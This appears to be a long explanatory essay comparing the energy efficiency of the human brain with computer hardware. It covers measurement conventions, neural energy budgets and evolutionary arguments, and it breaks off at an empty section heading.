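# Is the human brain the most efficient physical substrate for human-like intelligence?

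## What would it mean for the brain to be the most efficient substrate?

*The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives the weight of an adult human brain as about 1,350 grams and its energy needs as about 400 kilocalories a day, which is about 20 watts. The top-ranked supercomputer draws 29.58 megawatts, according to *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025). Many neuroscientists and engineers take this contrast to mean that the brain is the most efficient computer known, and some suspect that nothing made of silicon could do the same job with as little energy. Their suspicion is about the substrate, the physical material that carries out a computation, such as neural tissue or silicon chips.

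Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, call biological brains "by far the most energy efficient computing devices that we know". Their evidence is that a human brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer. But power measures only how fast a device uses energy, and efficiency also depends on how much the device gets done in that time. A 20-megawatt machine uses as much energy in one second as a brain uses in eleven and a half days, so it would be more efficient than the brain only if it did more than eleven and a half days' worth of human thinking in that second.

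Some versions of the claim estimate how much computation the brain does as well as how much power it uses. Advait Madhavan, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes in NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices* that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^18 mathematical operations a second on 20 watts, while the Frontier supercomputer needs 20 megawatts to match that rate. When a reader asked how this was measured, Madhavan replied that the calculations were back-of-the-envelope and that published estimates run from 10^15 to 10^18. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 10^13 to 10^16. At 10^13, the brain's millionfold lead over Frontier shrinks to tenfold, with the same power figures. Chiel and colleagues concede that the brain's efficiency may stay unknown until someone establishes a biological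 equivalent of a computer's arithmetic step.

### How brains and chips compute

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons. When their combined effect crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fibre called the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes them, which is a large part of how brains learn.

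All this takes energy even when little seems to be happening. Pumps in the cell membrane keep potassium concentrated inside the neuron and sodium outside. This imbalance maintains a voltage across the membrane, often about -60 millivolts, that lets the cell respond quickly. Signals let ions flow back across the membrane, and the pumps then have to restore the imbalance. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with usable energy. The brain makes the vast majority of its ATP from glucose, as Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) explains.

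The standard estimate of 86 billion neurons is less certain than it appears. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to four male brains and found that the two available studies, which cover nine brains in total, support averages from 61 to 99 billion. Synapses are even harder to count. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, collected estimates from 1,000 to about 30,000 per neuron, and researchers commonly work with a total between 10^14 and 10^15. The figure of 20 watts is also approximate. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives 15 to 25 watts, and Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, use 12. A factor of two hardly matters in this subject, where disputed estimates often differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

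Computer chips are made of transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches. In AI work, the switches spend most of their time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results to a running total. An artificial neural network stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, called parameters, and produces an answer by repeatedly multiplying by them. AI accelerators are chips that do an enormous number of these operations in parallel. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested accelerators that draw between 145 and 1,000 watts and have 40 to 768 gigabytes of memory.

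An ordinary computer stores its parameters in memory separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic, so it has to move each parameter before using it. Moving the data takes far more energy than the arithmetic, according to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026). A synapse doesn't need this transfer, because its strength is both the stored value and what acts on the signal. Comparisons at the level of parts therefore usually pair one synaptic operation, meaning one spike's effect at one synapse, with one multiply-and-add. *More than MACs* (2025) uses that pairing but calls it "undoubtedly reductive", because a synapse, unlike a multiplication, releases chemicals at particular times and partly at random.

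### Output, cost, boundary and rivals

Efficiency is output divided by the resource used to produce it, such as words per joule or skill gained per example. A small change in how either is measured can change the result a lot. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared AI systems from 2023 and 2025 that were small enough to run on local hardware. For the same systems answering the same questions, accuracy per watt improved 5.3 times and accuracy per joule improved 18 times. The gain per joule was larger because the newer hardware also finished sooner, which reduces the energy used but not the power drawn.

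Their result also shows why the substrate needs to be distinguished from the design. Of the 18-fold gain, a factor of about 3.1 came from better models and about 5.9 from better hardware, so part of the gain had nothing to do with silicon. Comparing a person with an AI system likewise means comparing two designs as well as two materials, and the less efficient one may have a good material and a poor design. If a differently wired brain of the same tissue could think as well on 10 watts, neural tissue might still be the best substrate, but the human brain would not be the best use of it.

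Besides an output and a measure of resource use, a claim of efficiency needs an accounting boundary, which sets what resource use counts. *The restless brain* (Raichle, 2015) reports that the brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight and uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. A demanding task often adds less than 5 percent to the brain's energy use. Hard thought therefore uses about 1 watt if only the extra effort counts, 20 watts if the whole brain counts, and 100 watts if the body that supports it counts too, a hundredfold range for the same person doing the same task.

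The energy use of machines can also be counted in different ways. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the energy used by the accelerator but not by the rest of the computer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, prefers to count the energy per question after training, Fortune (2026) reported. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) say the brain uses orders of magnitude less energy for learning over a lifetime. These positions can both be correct because they are about different quantities.

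The claim also depends on which machines the brain is compared with. Chiel and colleagues consider only devices "that we know", meaning existing machines, and a new product could make such a claim false next year. A stronger claim covers machines that engineers could plausibly build by extending known methods. The strongest covers every physically possible machine, up to bounds such as the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit must release. Benchmarks could not establish this last claim, because most of those machines do not exist. Establishing it would require an argument from physics that no machine can do better, and one sound design for a better machine would refute it. Calling the brain "the most efficient substrate" without qualification suggests the strongest claim, but the evidence offered usually supports only the claim about existing machines.

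### Why bits per joule need conventions

Measuring efficiency in a neutral physical unit, such as bits of information per joule, does not avoid these problems. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose two such metrics. One divides the new information that a system has stored about its environment by the energy it used. The other divides the system's control by the energy it used, where control is the number of distinguishable outcomes the system can reliably bring about, expressed in bits. They argue, with a proof, that comparisons on either metric are meaningful only when the system's boundary, the time horizon and the conventions for counting energy use are explicit.

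Suppose an environment contains *n* unknown bits, and a machine receives a memory of *n* digits, all set to zero. The machine flips each digit whose counterpart in the environment is a 1, which makes its memory a perfect copy. No step erases anything, so in principle the machine can release arbitrarily little heat by working slowly enough. Its score therefore has no upper limit, because it can gain *n* bits while dissipating almost no energy.

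Preparing the blank memory takes energy, which is spent outside the boundary and so isn't counted. Once the boundary includes that preparation, and the machine has to reuse its memory from one episode to the next, the score again has a physical upper limit. Brains and AI models also arrive at a task already prepared, brains by evolution and upbringing and AI models by training. A comparison that counts preparation for only one side has the same flaw.

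The horizon matters just as much. As a worked example, Takahashi and Hayashi compare two public language models of different sizes from the Pythia family. The larger model predicts text better, saving about 0.46 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), or about 4.5 × 10^8 bits over a test of a billion tokens. It also took about 4.4 × 10^9 more joules to train, so it saved roughly 0.1 bits per joule of extra training energy. But the length of the test is a choice, and doubling it to two billion tokens would double that figure to about 0.2 for the same pair of models.

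The pair ask researchers to state whether they count all the energy used (20 watts for the brain) or only the energy above idling (1 watt). They also want researchers to report speed alongside efficiency, because the copying in their proof takes longer and longer as the heat it releases approaches zero.

### The Pareto frontier

If energy trades against time, one ratio cannot settle which machine is better. Take three invented machines that learn to read X-rays to the same accuracy:

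| Machine | Energy (megajoules) | Time (hours) | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| B | 50 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| C | 60 | 5 | 1,000,000 |

C cannot be the most efficient design, because B uses less energy and less time, and no more data. Neither A nor B is more efficient on every metric, since A uses less energy but B is faster. Both lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that cannot improve on one metric without getting worse on another.

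We can call A or B the best only after setting an exchange rate between energy, time and data. If we ignore data and price a megajoule and an hour at one dollar each, A costs $102 and B costs $51. If the price of an hour falls to ten cents, A costs $12 and B costs $50.10. The better choice switches from B to A because the buyer values time less, even though the machines are the same.

Being on the frontier is therefore a much weaker distinction than being best, and sometimes it means almost nothing. A machine that needed only 999 examples would be on the frontier even if it used as much electricity as a city does in a decade. Adding a metric can also put more machines on the frontier. If C were the cheapest to buy, for example, it would return to the frontier once price was included. Comparing a machine with more rivals can remove it, as a fourth machine that needed 1 megajoule, 50 hours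 and 500 examples would remove A. So the brain could be on the frontier among existing machines but not among possible ones, and being on either frontier would not show that it is the most efficient substrate.

### Human-like and general intelligence

The output is human-like intelligence, which ordinarily means the ability to do the range of cognitive tasks people do, to a human standard, by whatever means. A stricter definition also requires a machine to use the same processes as a brain.

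The choice between the two senses can settle the question in advance. Stiefel and Coggan lean towards the strict sense. They hold that a machine can equal human intelligence only by carrying out computations of comparable complexity, and they rule out programming shortcuts. They base their power estimate on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail, which needed 270 kilowatts for 10 million neurons. Scaled up to a human brain, that makes 2.7 gigawatts, more than 200 million times their figure for the brain itself. The simulation also took over eight hours to produce one second of brain activity.

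This is a fair estimate of the energy silicon needs to imitate tissue. But a person working through Frontier's arithmetic by hand, at a generous one multiplication a second, would use 20 joules on each. Frontier performs about 80 billion operations per joule, on Stiefel and Coggan's own figures. That doesn't mean brains are bad at thinking. Under the ordinary sense, silicon doesn't need to imitate tissue. The small language models that Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested could between them handle 88.7 percent of a large set of single-turn chat and reasoning queries, without simulating any biological neurons.

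Another output is general intelligence, the ability to reach goals or learn skills across many kinds of task, whether or not people are good at them. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) describes two influential definitions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define a machine's intelligence as its ability to reach its goals in many different environments, regardless of the resources it uses. François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so a system that reaches the same skill from less experience counts as more intelligent.

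Djordjevic proposes keeping capability and efficiency separate, and uses a toy example to show why a single test score captures neither. Two simulated agents learn which of two actions is safe, given one relevant signal and one that is noise. One agent learns the rule, while the other memorises every combination. Both finish training with perfect scores, but the memoriser uses 50 percent more energy. Across a thousand environments with varying amounts of noise, the rule learner succeeds 100 percent of the time and the memoriser 54 percent. A metric based on the training score would miss most of the difference between them, and one based only on tasks that people do well could miss just as much about a machine with different strengths.

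## What shows that evolution made brains save energy?

The main reason to expect brains to be efficient is evolutionary. The adult brain uses 20 percent of the body's energy, far out of proportion to its weight, and in early childhood, when synapses are forming and changing fastest, the share can reach half, according to Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*. Animals have to get this energy from food, which is often scarce. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) describes one version of this constraint, the expensive brain hypothesis, which holds that brains can grow over evolutionary time only if the animal takes in more energy or uses less in its other organs.

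Suppose two animals see equally well, but the visual neurons of one use a tenth less energy. The animal that uses less can survive on less food, or use the saved energy to grow and reproduce. If its offspring inherit the trait, the trait should spread. Over hundreds of millions of years, this process should produce brains that do a lot with each unit of energy.

The argument shows only that selection favours thrifty variants over the wasteful relatives they compete with, not over designs that never arose. Selection also favours more bits per joule only as far as this helps an animal leave more offspring. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) therefore claims only that more complex signalling uses more energy, and that this is enough to put wasteful codes at a disadvantage. It treats the amount of ATP needed per bit as an open empirical question.

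There is some evidence that scarcity affects brains on this timescale. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats and cattle, became isolated on a Mediterranean island, and its brain shrank to half the size found in similar animals of the same weight. The usual explanation is that the animal faced fewer predators and more competition for food (Niven, Anderson and Laughlin, 2007, *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*). But a smaller brain is no more efficient if it does proportionally less, so a test of efficiency has to measure what neurons do as well as how much energy they use.

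### Where the energy goes

Neurons use most of their signalling energy to pump out the sodium that each spike lets in, both along the axon and at the synapses that receive the spike. The pumps use one ATP molecule to push out three sodium ions, so researchers can calculate the energy used from an estimate of how many ions cross the membrane.

David Attwell and Simon Laughlin did this in 2001 for the grey matter of rodents, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled their method up to the larger neurons of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Jamadar and colleagues report a newer budget for grey matter as well. The three look quite different:

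| Use of energy (percent) | Rodent grey matter, 2001 | Grey matter, newer budget | Human cortex, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes travelling through the neuron | 47 | 9 | 13, including synaptic currents |
| Currents at receiving synapses | 34 | 49 | counted with spikes |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | 3 | 12 | under 2 |
| Keeping up the resting voltage | 13 | 20 | 38 |
| Upkeep unrelated to signalling | not included | 11 | almost half |

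The budgets differ partly because they include different things and partly because they use different firing rates for neurons. The rodent budget used a rate of about four spikes a second. Lennie instead calculated how many spikes the energy supply could support.

By his estimate, a single spike in a human cortical neuron uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, a little over half of them at the synapses that receive the spike. Brain scans of glucose use imply that the whole cortex makes about 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute. Experiments that disable the sodium pump suggest that pumping uses half of these, or 1.7 × 10^21. Maintaining resting voltages takes 1.3 × 10^21 of that, which leaves about 3.9 × 10^20 for pumping out the ions that spikes let in. This is enough for each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons to fire 0.16 times a second, or about once every six seconds.

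This rate is low compared with the 100 times a second that a neuron can briefly fire during a task. If working neurons fire 50 times a second and the rest stay silent, the energy supply allows only one neuron in 312 to work at a time. If neurons across the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at an average of 13 they would use more than the whole body does.

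Lennie also tried assumptions that all lower the estimated energy used per spike, and the average firing rate the cortex could sustain rose to 0.94 spikes a second. That is still well below the four a second that other researchers take as typical, which is 25 times his main estimate. He attributes the difference to electrodes picking up active neurons more easily than silent ones, which makes recordings exaggerate how active the cortex is. He may be right, but such a large gap shows that researchers know the basic quantities in these energy budgets only roughly.

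### Why few neurons fire at once

If spikes use a lot of energy, a code with few spikes saves energy. Suppose 100 neurons signal by which of them are active. If exactly one fires, there are 100 possible messages, so the single spike carries about 6.6 bits. If exactly 50 fire, there are about 10^29 possible messages, or 96 bits, which is less than two bits per spike. But silent neurons also use energy to maintain their resting voltage, so a huge population in which almost none ever fire would waste energy. The most efficient fraction of active neurons lies in between, and it falls as a spike uses more energy relative to a silent neuron.

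With Lennie's energy figures, a model that William Levy and Robert Baxter published in 1996 gives about 3 percent as the most energy-efficient fraction of neurons to have active at once. A similar model by Attwell and Laughlin gives 1 to 4 percent. Lennie estimated from the rise in glucose use that 1.6 to 4 percent of neurons are active in a strongly stimulated visual cortex. The match is good, but the two calculations share many of the same energy figures. By Lennie's figures, if 3 percent of neurons were active in the working regions, no more than about a tenth of the cortex could work at a time. He suggests that attention may partly be a way of deciding which regions get the energy.

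The energy available to each neuron also seems to be limited in other species. In 2011 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel compared six rodent and primate species, from mice to humans, and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only about 40 percent, although a human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Human neurons have longer branches than rat neurons, and Lennie estimates that each of their spikes uses 3.3 times as much energy, so with a similar amount of energy per neuron, they have to fire less often.

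*Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (2014) reports that energy use per synapse stays roughly constant from birth to adulthood in a given region of the cortex, at around 7,000 glucose molecules a second for a typical human or macaque synapse. The paper suggests that each region sets an optimal level for its synapses, but the data don't show that the level is optimal, since a quantity can stay constant without being the best one.

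### Why effort adds so little

Jamadar and colleagues also estimate that mental effort raises the whole brain's energy use by only about 5 percent. The increase can be much larger in one region. Lennie cites scans in which the visual cortex used about 50 percent more glucose when people went from darkness to a rich flickering display. But as the regions used for a task become more active, a set of regions that is busiest at rest becomes less active, and the total hardly changes.

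The brain uses 95 percent of its power before it is given any task, and Jamadar and colleagues think most of this energy is put to good use. Some of it keeps cells alive and maintains the voltages they need to signal, and some supports activity unrelated to the task, such as consolidating memories. They also point to an analysis, based on information theory, which suggests that constant background activity lets neurons respond quickly when something happens. If so, a quieter brain would use less energy at rest but respond more slowly. The energy used at rest would then be part of what thinking requires, and counting only the extra energy used during a task would badly understate the total.

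### Communication costs more than computation

Budgets like Lennie's divide energy use by part of the cell, while Levy and Victoria Calvert divided it by function. They count combining a neuron's inputs as computation, and sending the result elsewhere, mainly by spikes and transmitter release, as communication. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), a first version of the work, estimated that long-distance communication uses over 20 times as much energy as computation. In the version they published in 2021, computation in the cortex uses about 0.1 watts and communication about 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much.

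The ratio of 35 depends heavily on what counts as computation. *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit* (Levy, Berger and Fleidervish, 2014) defines it much more narrowly, as only the adding up of charges at the spot where a spike begins. Even the current that travels there from a synapse counts as communication. Communication then uses 99.998 percent of the energy, or about 50,000 times as much as computation. In all three versions, sending signals uses most of the energy, as moving data does in computer chips.

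Levy and Calvert used their budget to predict how many inputs a neuron should have. The reasoning is easier to see in a simplified form. Levy and colleagues take the information a neuron gains from *n* active inputs to grow as ½ log₂ *n*, while the energy grows in proportion to *n*. Going from 1,000 inputs to 2,000 therefore doubles the cost of the inputs and adds only half a bit. Now let each input cost one unit of energy, and let the neuron pay a fixed charge *K* to send its answer. Bits per unit of energy are then

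½ log₂ *n* / (*K* + *n*),

and this is highest when ln *n* = 1 + *K*/*n*. If communication were free, the best number of inputs would be about three. If sending the answer costs as much as 13,200 inputs, the best number is about 2,000. A neuron that has to pay a lot to send a message does better to gather plenty of evidence first.

Levy and Calvert's own function is more detailed. With the energy figures from their audit, it gives an optimum of about 2,000 effective inputs, which are the synaptic transmissions that get through for each spike the neuron fires. A second estimate in the same paper gives 2,500. The two agree well, but other reasonable figures don't match them. Lennie gives a human cortical neuron 17,500 synapses and assumes that half of all transmissions fail. If the neuron fires as often as its neighbours, that makes about 8,750 effective inputs, more than four times the prediction.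 Since published counts of synapses per neuron differ thirtyfold, almost any prediction in the thousands would come close to one of them.

### Wiring economy

If communication is the brain's largest use of energy, the layout of its wiring should greatly affect how much energy it uses. Most connections in the brain are short. *Making BREAD* describes the wiring as a small-world network, in which two distant cortical neurons almost never connect directly, but a signal can get from one to the other in a few steps. The long axons mostly run through white matter, where they have a fatty coating and few ion channels. White matter makes up about half of the brain and uses less energy than grey matter.

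Some brain regions, though, act as hubs with many connections to distant parts of the brain, so the brain doesn't simply minimise wiring. Jamadar and colleagues report that these hubs use more glucose than other regions. A brain without them would use less energy, but signals would need more steps to cross it.

Short wires also have advantages besides saving energy. Laughlin and Sejnowski, in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, recall that the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal explained the shapes of neurons by savings of time, space and material, long before anyone could measure how much energy a spike uses. A shorter axon delivers its signal sooner and leaves more room in the skull, so it would be useful even if it saved no energy. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size* argues that larger brains probably sacrifice some computational power to limit their size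 and biochemical demands. Because limiting size and saving energy both favor short wires, it is difficult to say how much of the brain's layout is due to energy.

### The eyes of four flies

Niven and colleagues measured both information transmission and energy use in photoreceptors, the cells in the eye that turn light into a voltage. They compared the same type of photoreceptor in four fly species: two small fruit flies, a blowfly and a fleshfly. They inserted fine electrodes into the eyes of living flies and showed each cell a randomly flickering light many times. They treated the part of the response that repeated as signal and the rest as noise, and used the two to calculate how many bits the cell transmitted per second. They then used the cell's voltage and electrical resistance to estimate how many ions crossed its membrane, and so how much ATP its pumps needed. Their estimate for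 a blowfly photoreceptor in bright light was 7 billion ATP molecules per second, close to the 6.5 billion that other researchers had calculated from the retina's oxygen use.

In bright light, the common fruit fly's cells transmitted about 200 bits a second and the fleshfly's over 1,000. This roughly fivefold increase took about 25 times as much energy. At the same transmission rate, the two large flies' cells still used about ten times as much energy per bit as the common fruit fly's. One reason is that a cell built for high rates uses more energy all the time. In the dark, each cell used energy at about a fifth of its maximum rate just to stay ready, which in blowflies takes about 2 percent of the whole animal's resting energy.

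Across the four species, energy use rose roughly as the maximum information rate to the power of 1.7, although Niven and colleagues call the exponent preliminary because it rests on only four points. With that exponent, a cell with twice the capacity needs about 3.2 times the energy, while two cells of the original capacity need only twice as much. Spreading information over many slow cells therefore saves energy, provided that they don't all carry the same information. Niven and colleagues point to the guinea pig's retina, where over 60 percent of the information leaves through slower cells that use less energy.

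These results are good evidence that excess capacity uses a lot of energy, which gives selection something to act on, but poor evidence that evolution maximises bits per joule. The fruit fly's photoreceptor transmits far more bits per joule than the fleshfly's, yet the fleshfly still has the version that uses more energy, presumably because it flies faster and needs to see fast movement. Both photoreceptors could be on the Pareto frontier for speed and energy. The comparison suggests that selection favours the performance an animal needs without using energy on more. Niven and colleagues left open whether the cells use their energy in the best possible way.

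### A synapse in the rat's visual system

In *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses*, Harris, Engl and colleagues (2019) studied the synapses that carry visual signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to the cortex. A stronger synapse passes on more information but also lets in more sodium, which the receiving cell has to pump out using ATP. Harris and colleagues asked whether the synapse's natural strength maximizes the total information passed on or the information per ATP molecule.

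They began with a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron receiving thousands of background inputs. They multiplied the strength of the thalamic synapses by factors from 0 to 9.6 and measured how much information the neuron's output carried about one incoming spike train. Information per ATP peaked at the natural strength. Making the synapses 20 percent stronger raised the information by about 16 percent, but energy use rose roughly in proportion to strength, so information per ATP fell by about 3 percent. When they removed inhibitory inputs from the model, the peak moved to 0.8 times the natural strength.

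They then repeated the test on six neurons in slices of rat brain. An electronic circuit injected current into each cell to imitate synapses between 0.1 and 3 times the normal strength. Efficiency again peaked near normal synaptic strength, but so did the total information, so these recordings don't show whether synapses are tuned for efficiency or simply to transmit as much as possible. Harris and colleagues think this happened because they had to inject all the current at the cell body instead of on the branches, where real synapses are.

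The better evidence for Harris and colleagues' view comes from the model and from their earlier experiments on the synapse between the retina and the thalamus. In those experiments, larger currents would have carried more information, but currents of the natural size carried the most information per ATP. Harris and colleagues say they had too few cells, and tested too few strengths near the natural one, to claim that information per ATP peaks exactly there.

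### What hungry mice give up

Both of those studies look at brains as evolution left them, whereas Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) changed the energy supply for their paper *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*. They restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until the mice were at 85 percent of their normal weight. They let every mouse eat its fill before each recording, so that they would measure the effects of a long shortage rather than that day's hunger.

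While the awake mice watched films of natural scenes, neurons in their visual cortex received 29 percent less excitatory current than those of well-fed mice, so they needed 29 percent less ATP to pump the ions back. The neurons fired just as often as before. A fluorescent sensor in another group of mice confirmed that the visual cortex used ATP more slowly.

The cells kept up their firing in two ways. Their electrical resistance rose by 22 percent, so a given current had a larger effect on the voltage, and their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for a spike. These changes made up for the weaker input but also made the neurons less selective, because small random fluctuations set off spikes more easily. A neuron that normally responds to lines at one angle responded to a 32 percent wider range of angles, and the mice became worse at telling similar patterns apart.

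Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin in proportion to how much fat there is. Food-restricted mice had less leptin, and when Padamsey and colleagues gave them some, their visual precision came back. Since leptin was enough to restore it, and the mice had eaten before the recordings, the loss of precision was not just the result of neurons running out of fuel. Precise vision uses more energy, so reducing precision when fat reserves are low looks like a mechanism for saving energy. Such a mechanism is hard to explain if energy had no influence on how the cortex evolved.

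A mouse that uses less energy and sees less well has traded some vision for energy savings. Its efficiency could have gone up or down, so this doesn't show that the cortex maximises information per ATP. *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* presents a model in which weaker synapses are an efficient response to scarce energy, but that model encodes how strong a stimulus is, not the angle of a line.

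The effect is also not universal. In *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, the same group reports that food restriction did not significantly change energy use or coding precision in the visual cortex of female mice. Females under food restriction lose muscle and bone more readily than males do and are more likely to suspend reproduction, so they may protect the cortex by saving energy elsewhere in the body. Even if they don't, selection acts on the whole animal, and it can leave a brain that uses a lot of energy if other savings reduce fitness less.

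### Is the fit a coincidence?

A measured property of the brain could sit close to a calculated energy optimum by luck, and a crude calculation shows roughly how often that might happen. If the strength of a synapse were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.3 to 3 times its natural value on a logarithmic scale, it would land within 25 percent of the optimum about one time in five. Two independent synapses would both do so about one time in twenty. So a single match is weak evidence, and the two that Harris and colleagues report are suggestive. Many more would be convincing, as long as researchers also published the cases that didn't match.

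A more serious worry is that researchers choose what to optimise. *Energy-information trade-off makes the cortical critical power law the optimal coding* (2024) examines a mathematical regularity in how the cortex spreads its activity over different features of a stimulus. When the paper measures performance by combining coding accuracy with an energy cost, the pattern seen in real brains is the best one. The result holds for a broad class of energy costs, which the paper presents as a strength. It also means the fit can't be used to show that energy is the reason for the pattern, because any other cost that grew with neural activity in the same way would predict the same pattern.

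Levy and his co-authors are unusually open about this freedom. Their 2014 paper starts from "one glaring failure" of the energy hypothesis, that a neuron appears to use more than ten million times the Landauer limit for each bit. They then redefine computation so that one part of it comes close to the limit. In the 2020 paper, they again look for a definition of computation "that is optimal given explicit constraints", and offer the energy audit as support for the idea that nature uses this definition. Looking for the right definition is reasonable, but a theory can't get credit for fitting facts that its definitions were chosen to fit. It needs to predict something else. The number of inputs per neuron is such a prediction, but a real test of it would require a much better count of working synapses.

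Other features have more than one possible purpose. Synapses often fail to release any transmitter when a spike arrives, and theorists have explained this as a way to save energy. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* finds that in an artificial network, unreliable synapses save energy and also help the network learn new things without forgetting old ones. If real synapses work the same way, selection for better memory could have made them unreliable even if food was never scarce.

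Researchers can also build a system that has to save energy and see whether it comes to resemble a brain. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* describes artificial networks that learned to use less energy while receiving sequences of inputs. They began to predict the next input and suppress the part they had predicted, which many neuroscientists think the cortex does too. The result held when the researchers varied the assumed energy used by spikes from zero to ten times their estimate. So pressure to save energy is enough to produce predictive coding. This doesn't show that it did so in animals, because predicting what will happen next helps them in many other ways.

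The leptin experiment is the strongest evidence in this group because it doesn't depend on anyone choosing what counts as optimal. Male mice lost precision when their energy reserves were low and regained it when the hormone signalled that reserves were adequate. This supports the claim that energy has shaped the brain, but not the much stronger claim that brains are as efficient as they could be. Jamadar and colleagues describe the brain as organised to minimise energy use while maximising computation, but they acknowledge that work on how evolution balanced the two relies largely on modelling.

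Levy and colleagues make the more limited claim that organisms in general are not optimal, but small parts of them can be, on average, where conditions inside the body have stayed the same for a very long time. Ion channels and synapses fit that description well. The parts of the human cortex that support reading, memory and emotion fit it less well, because they expanded relatively recently. Jamadar and colleagues report that signalling in these expanded regions uses up to 67 percent more energy than signalling in the older regions that handle sensation and movement.

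## Why might evolution have missed better designs?

The newest regions of the human cortex may not have had time to become energy-efficient. Lack of time is only one reason evolution can miss a better design, and Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, give a useful way of sorting these reasons. To judge when drugs or genetic changes could improve the human body, they propose a test called the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an improvement, why have people not already evolved to have it? When nobody has a good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback.

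Evolution might have missed a better design for three kinds of reason. Conditions may have changed since our ancestors were hunter-gatherers, so that an old compromise no longer makes sense. Selection favours leaving descendants, and people may want something different. Or the better design may need materials or steps that weren't available to evolution.

The same answers could explain why a machine might outperform the brain, but designing such a machine is harder than adjusting a brain. A doctor who adjusts a brain keeps everything that already works. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this to fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads, which is far easier than designing a car. Someone who builds a thinking machine from silicon has to design the whole system. So a good answer to the challenge removes one reason to doubt that a better design exists, but it doesn't show that engineers can find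 one.

### Food and the birth canal

The brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together use 70 percent of the body's resting energy, which left our ancestors little to spare for a brain that used more. In newborns, the brain alone uses about 60 percent. Upright walking keeps the birth canal narrow, which has also limited the size of babies' heads. Brains could have grown more after birth, but *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) points out that a longer childhood was much more dangerous for hunter-gatherers than it is now.

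None of this limits a machine, which can draw megawatts and fill a building. But that mostly lets the machine be bigger, and doesn't by itself help it do more with each joule. Scarce food should have pushed brains to save energy, while an engineer with cheap electricity can tolerate some waste. If the metric is energy, a machine's freedom from food scarcity is a poor reason to expect it to be more efficient than the brain.

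Head size is a better reason, because a brain that uses less energy may need more space. Neural codes that use fewer spikes need more neurons, which take up room. Because a baby's skull has to fit through the mother's pelvis, the brain may have fewer neurons, each firing more often, than would be best for energy alone. A machine could be larger, but it would then need longer wires, which also use energy.

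### What a brain does besides think

Natural selection never favoured mathematics or reading as such. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and Bostrom and Sandberg note that hunter-gatherers seem to have had little need to count beyond five or ten. In their update, they suggest that better symbol manipulation might be worth having even if it left less cortex for smell, navigation or detecting movement. For most of human history, that tradeoff would have done far more harm than good. The designer of a machine that only has to prove theorems can accept it, because the machine doesn't need those other abilities.

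A brain also has to keep a body alive, grow from a single fertilised cell, be useful long before it is finished, and repair itself for decades without shutting down. Lennie estimates that almost half of the energy the human cortex uses goes to upkeep unrelated to signalling. A chip does none of this work, because a factory builds it and a technician replaces it when it fails. How much energy this saves depends on whether we count the energy used by factories and technicians.

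Barton and Barrett (2025) argue in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that there is no clear line between the brain's work for the body and its thinking. If so, we can't work out how much power thinking uses by subtracting the body's share from the brain's 20 watts. Visual connections run through most of the cortex, including its frontal regions, and the later visual areas also take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers. These later areas differ most between humans and macaques. A macaque's primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, is 51 percent of the size of a human's, but its later visual areas are only 14 percent of the size.

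If Barton and Barrett are right, much of the brain tissue that controls the human body also does the thinking, so a brain that didn't have to control a body would save less tissue than one might expect. Their argument is about animal brains, though, and language models can answer questions without ever having controlled a body.

### Materials and steps out of reach

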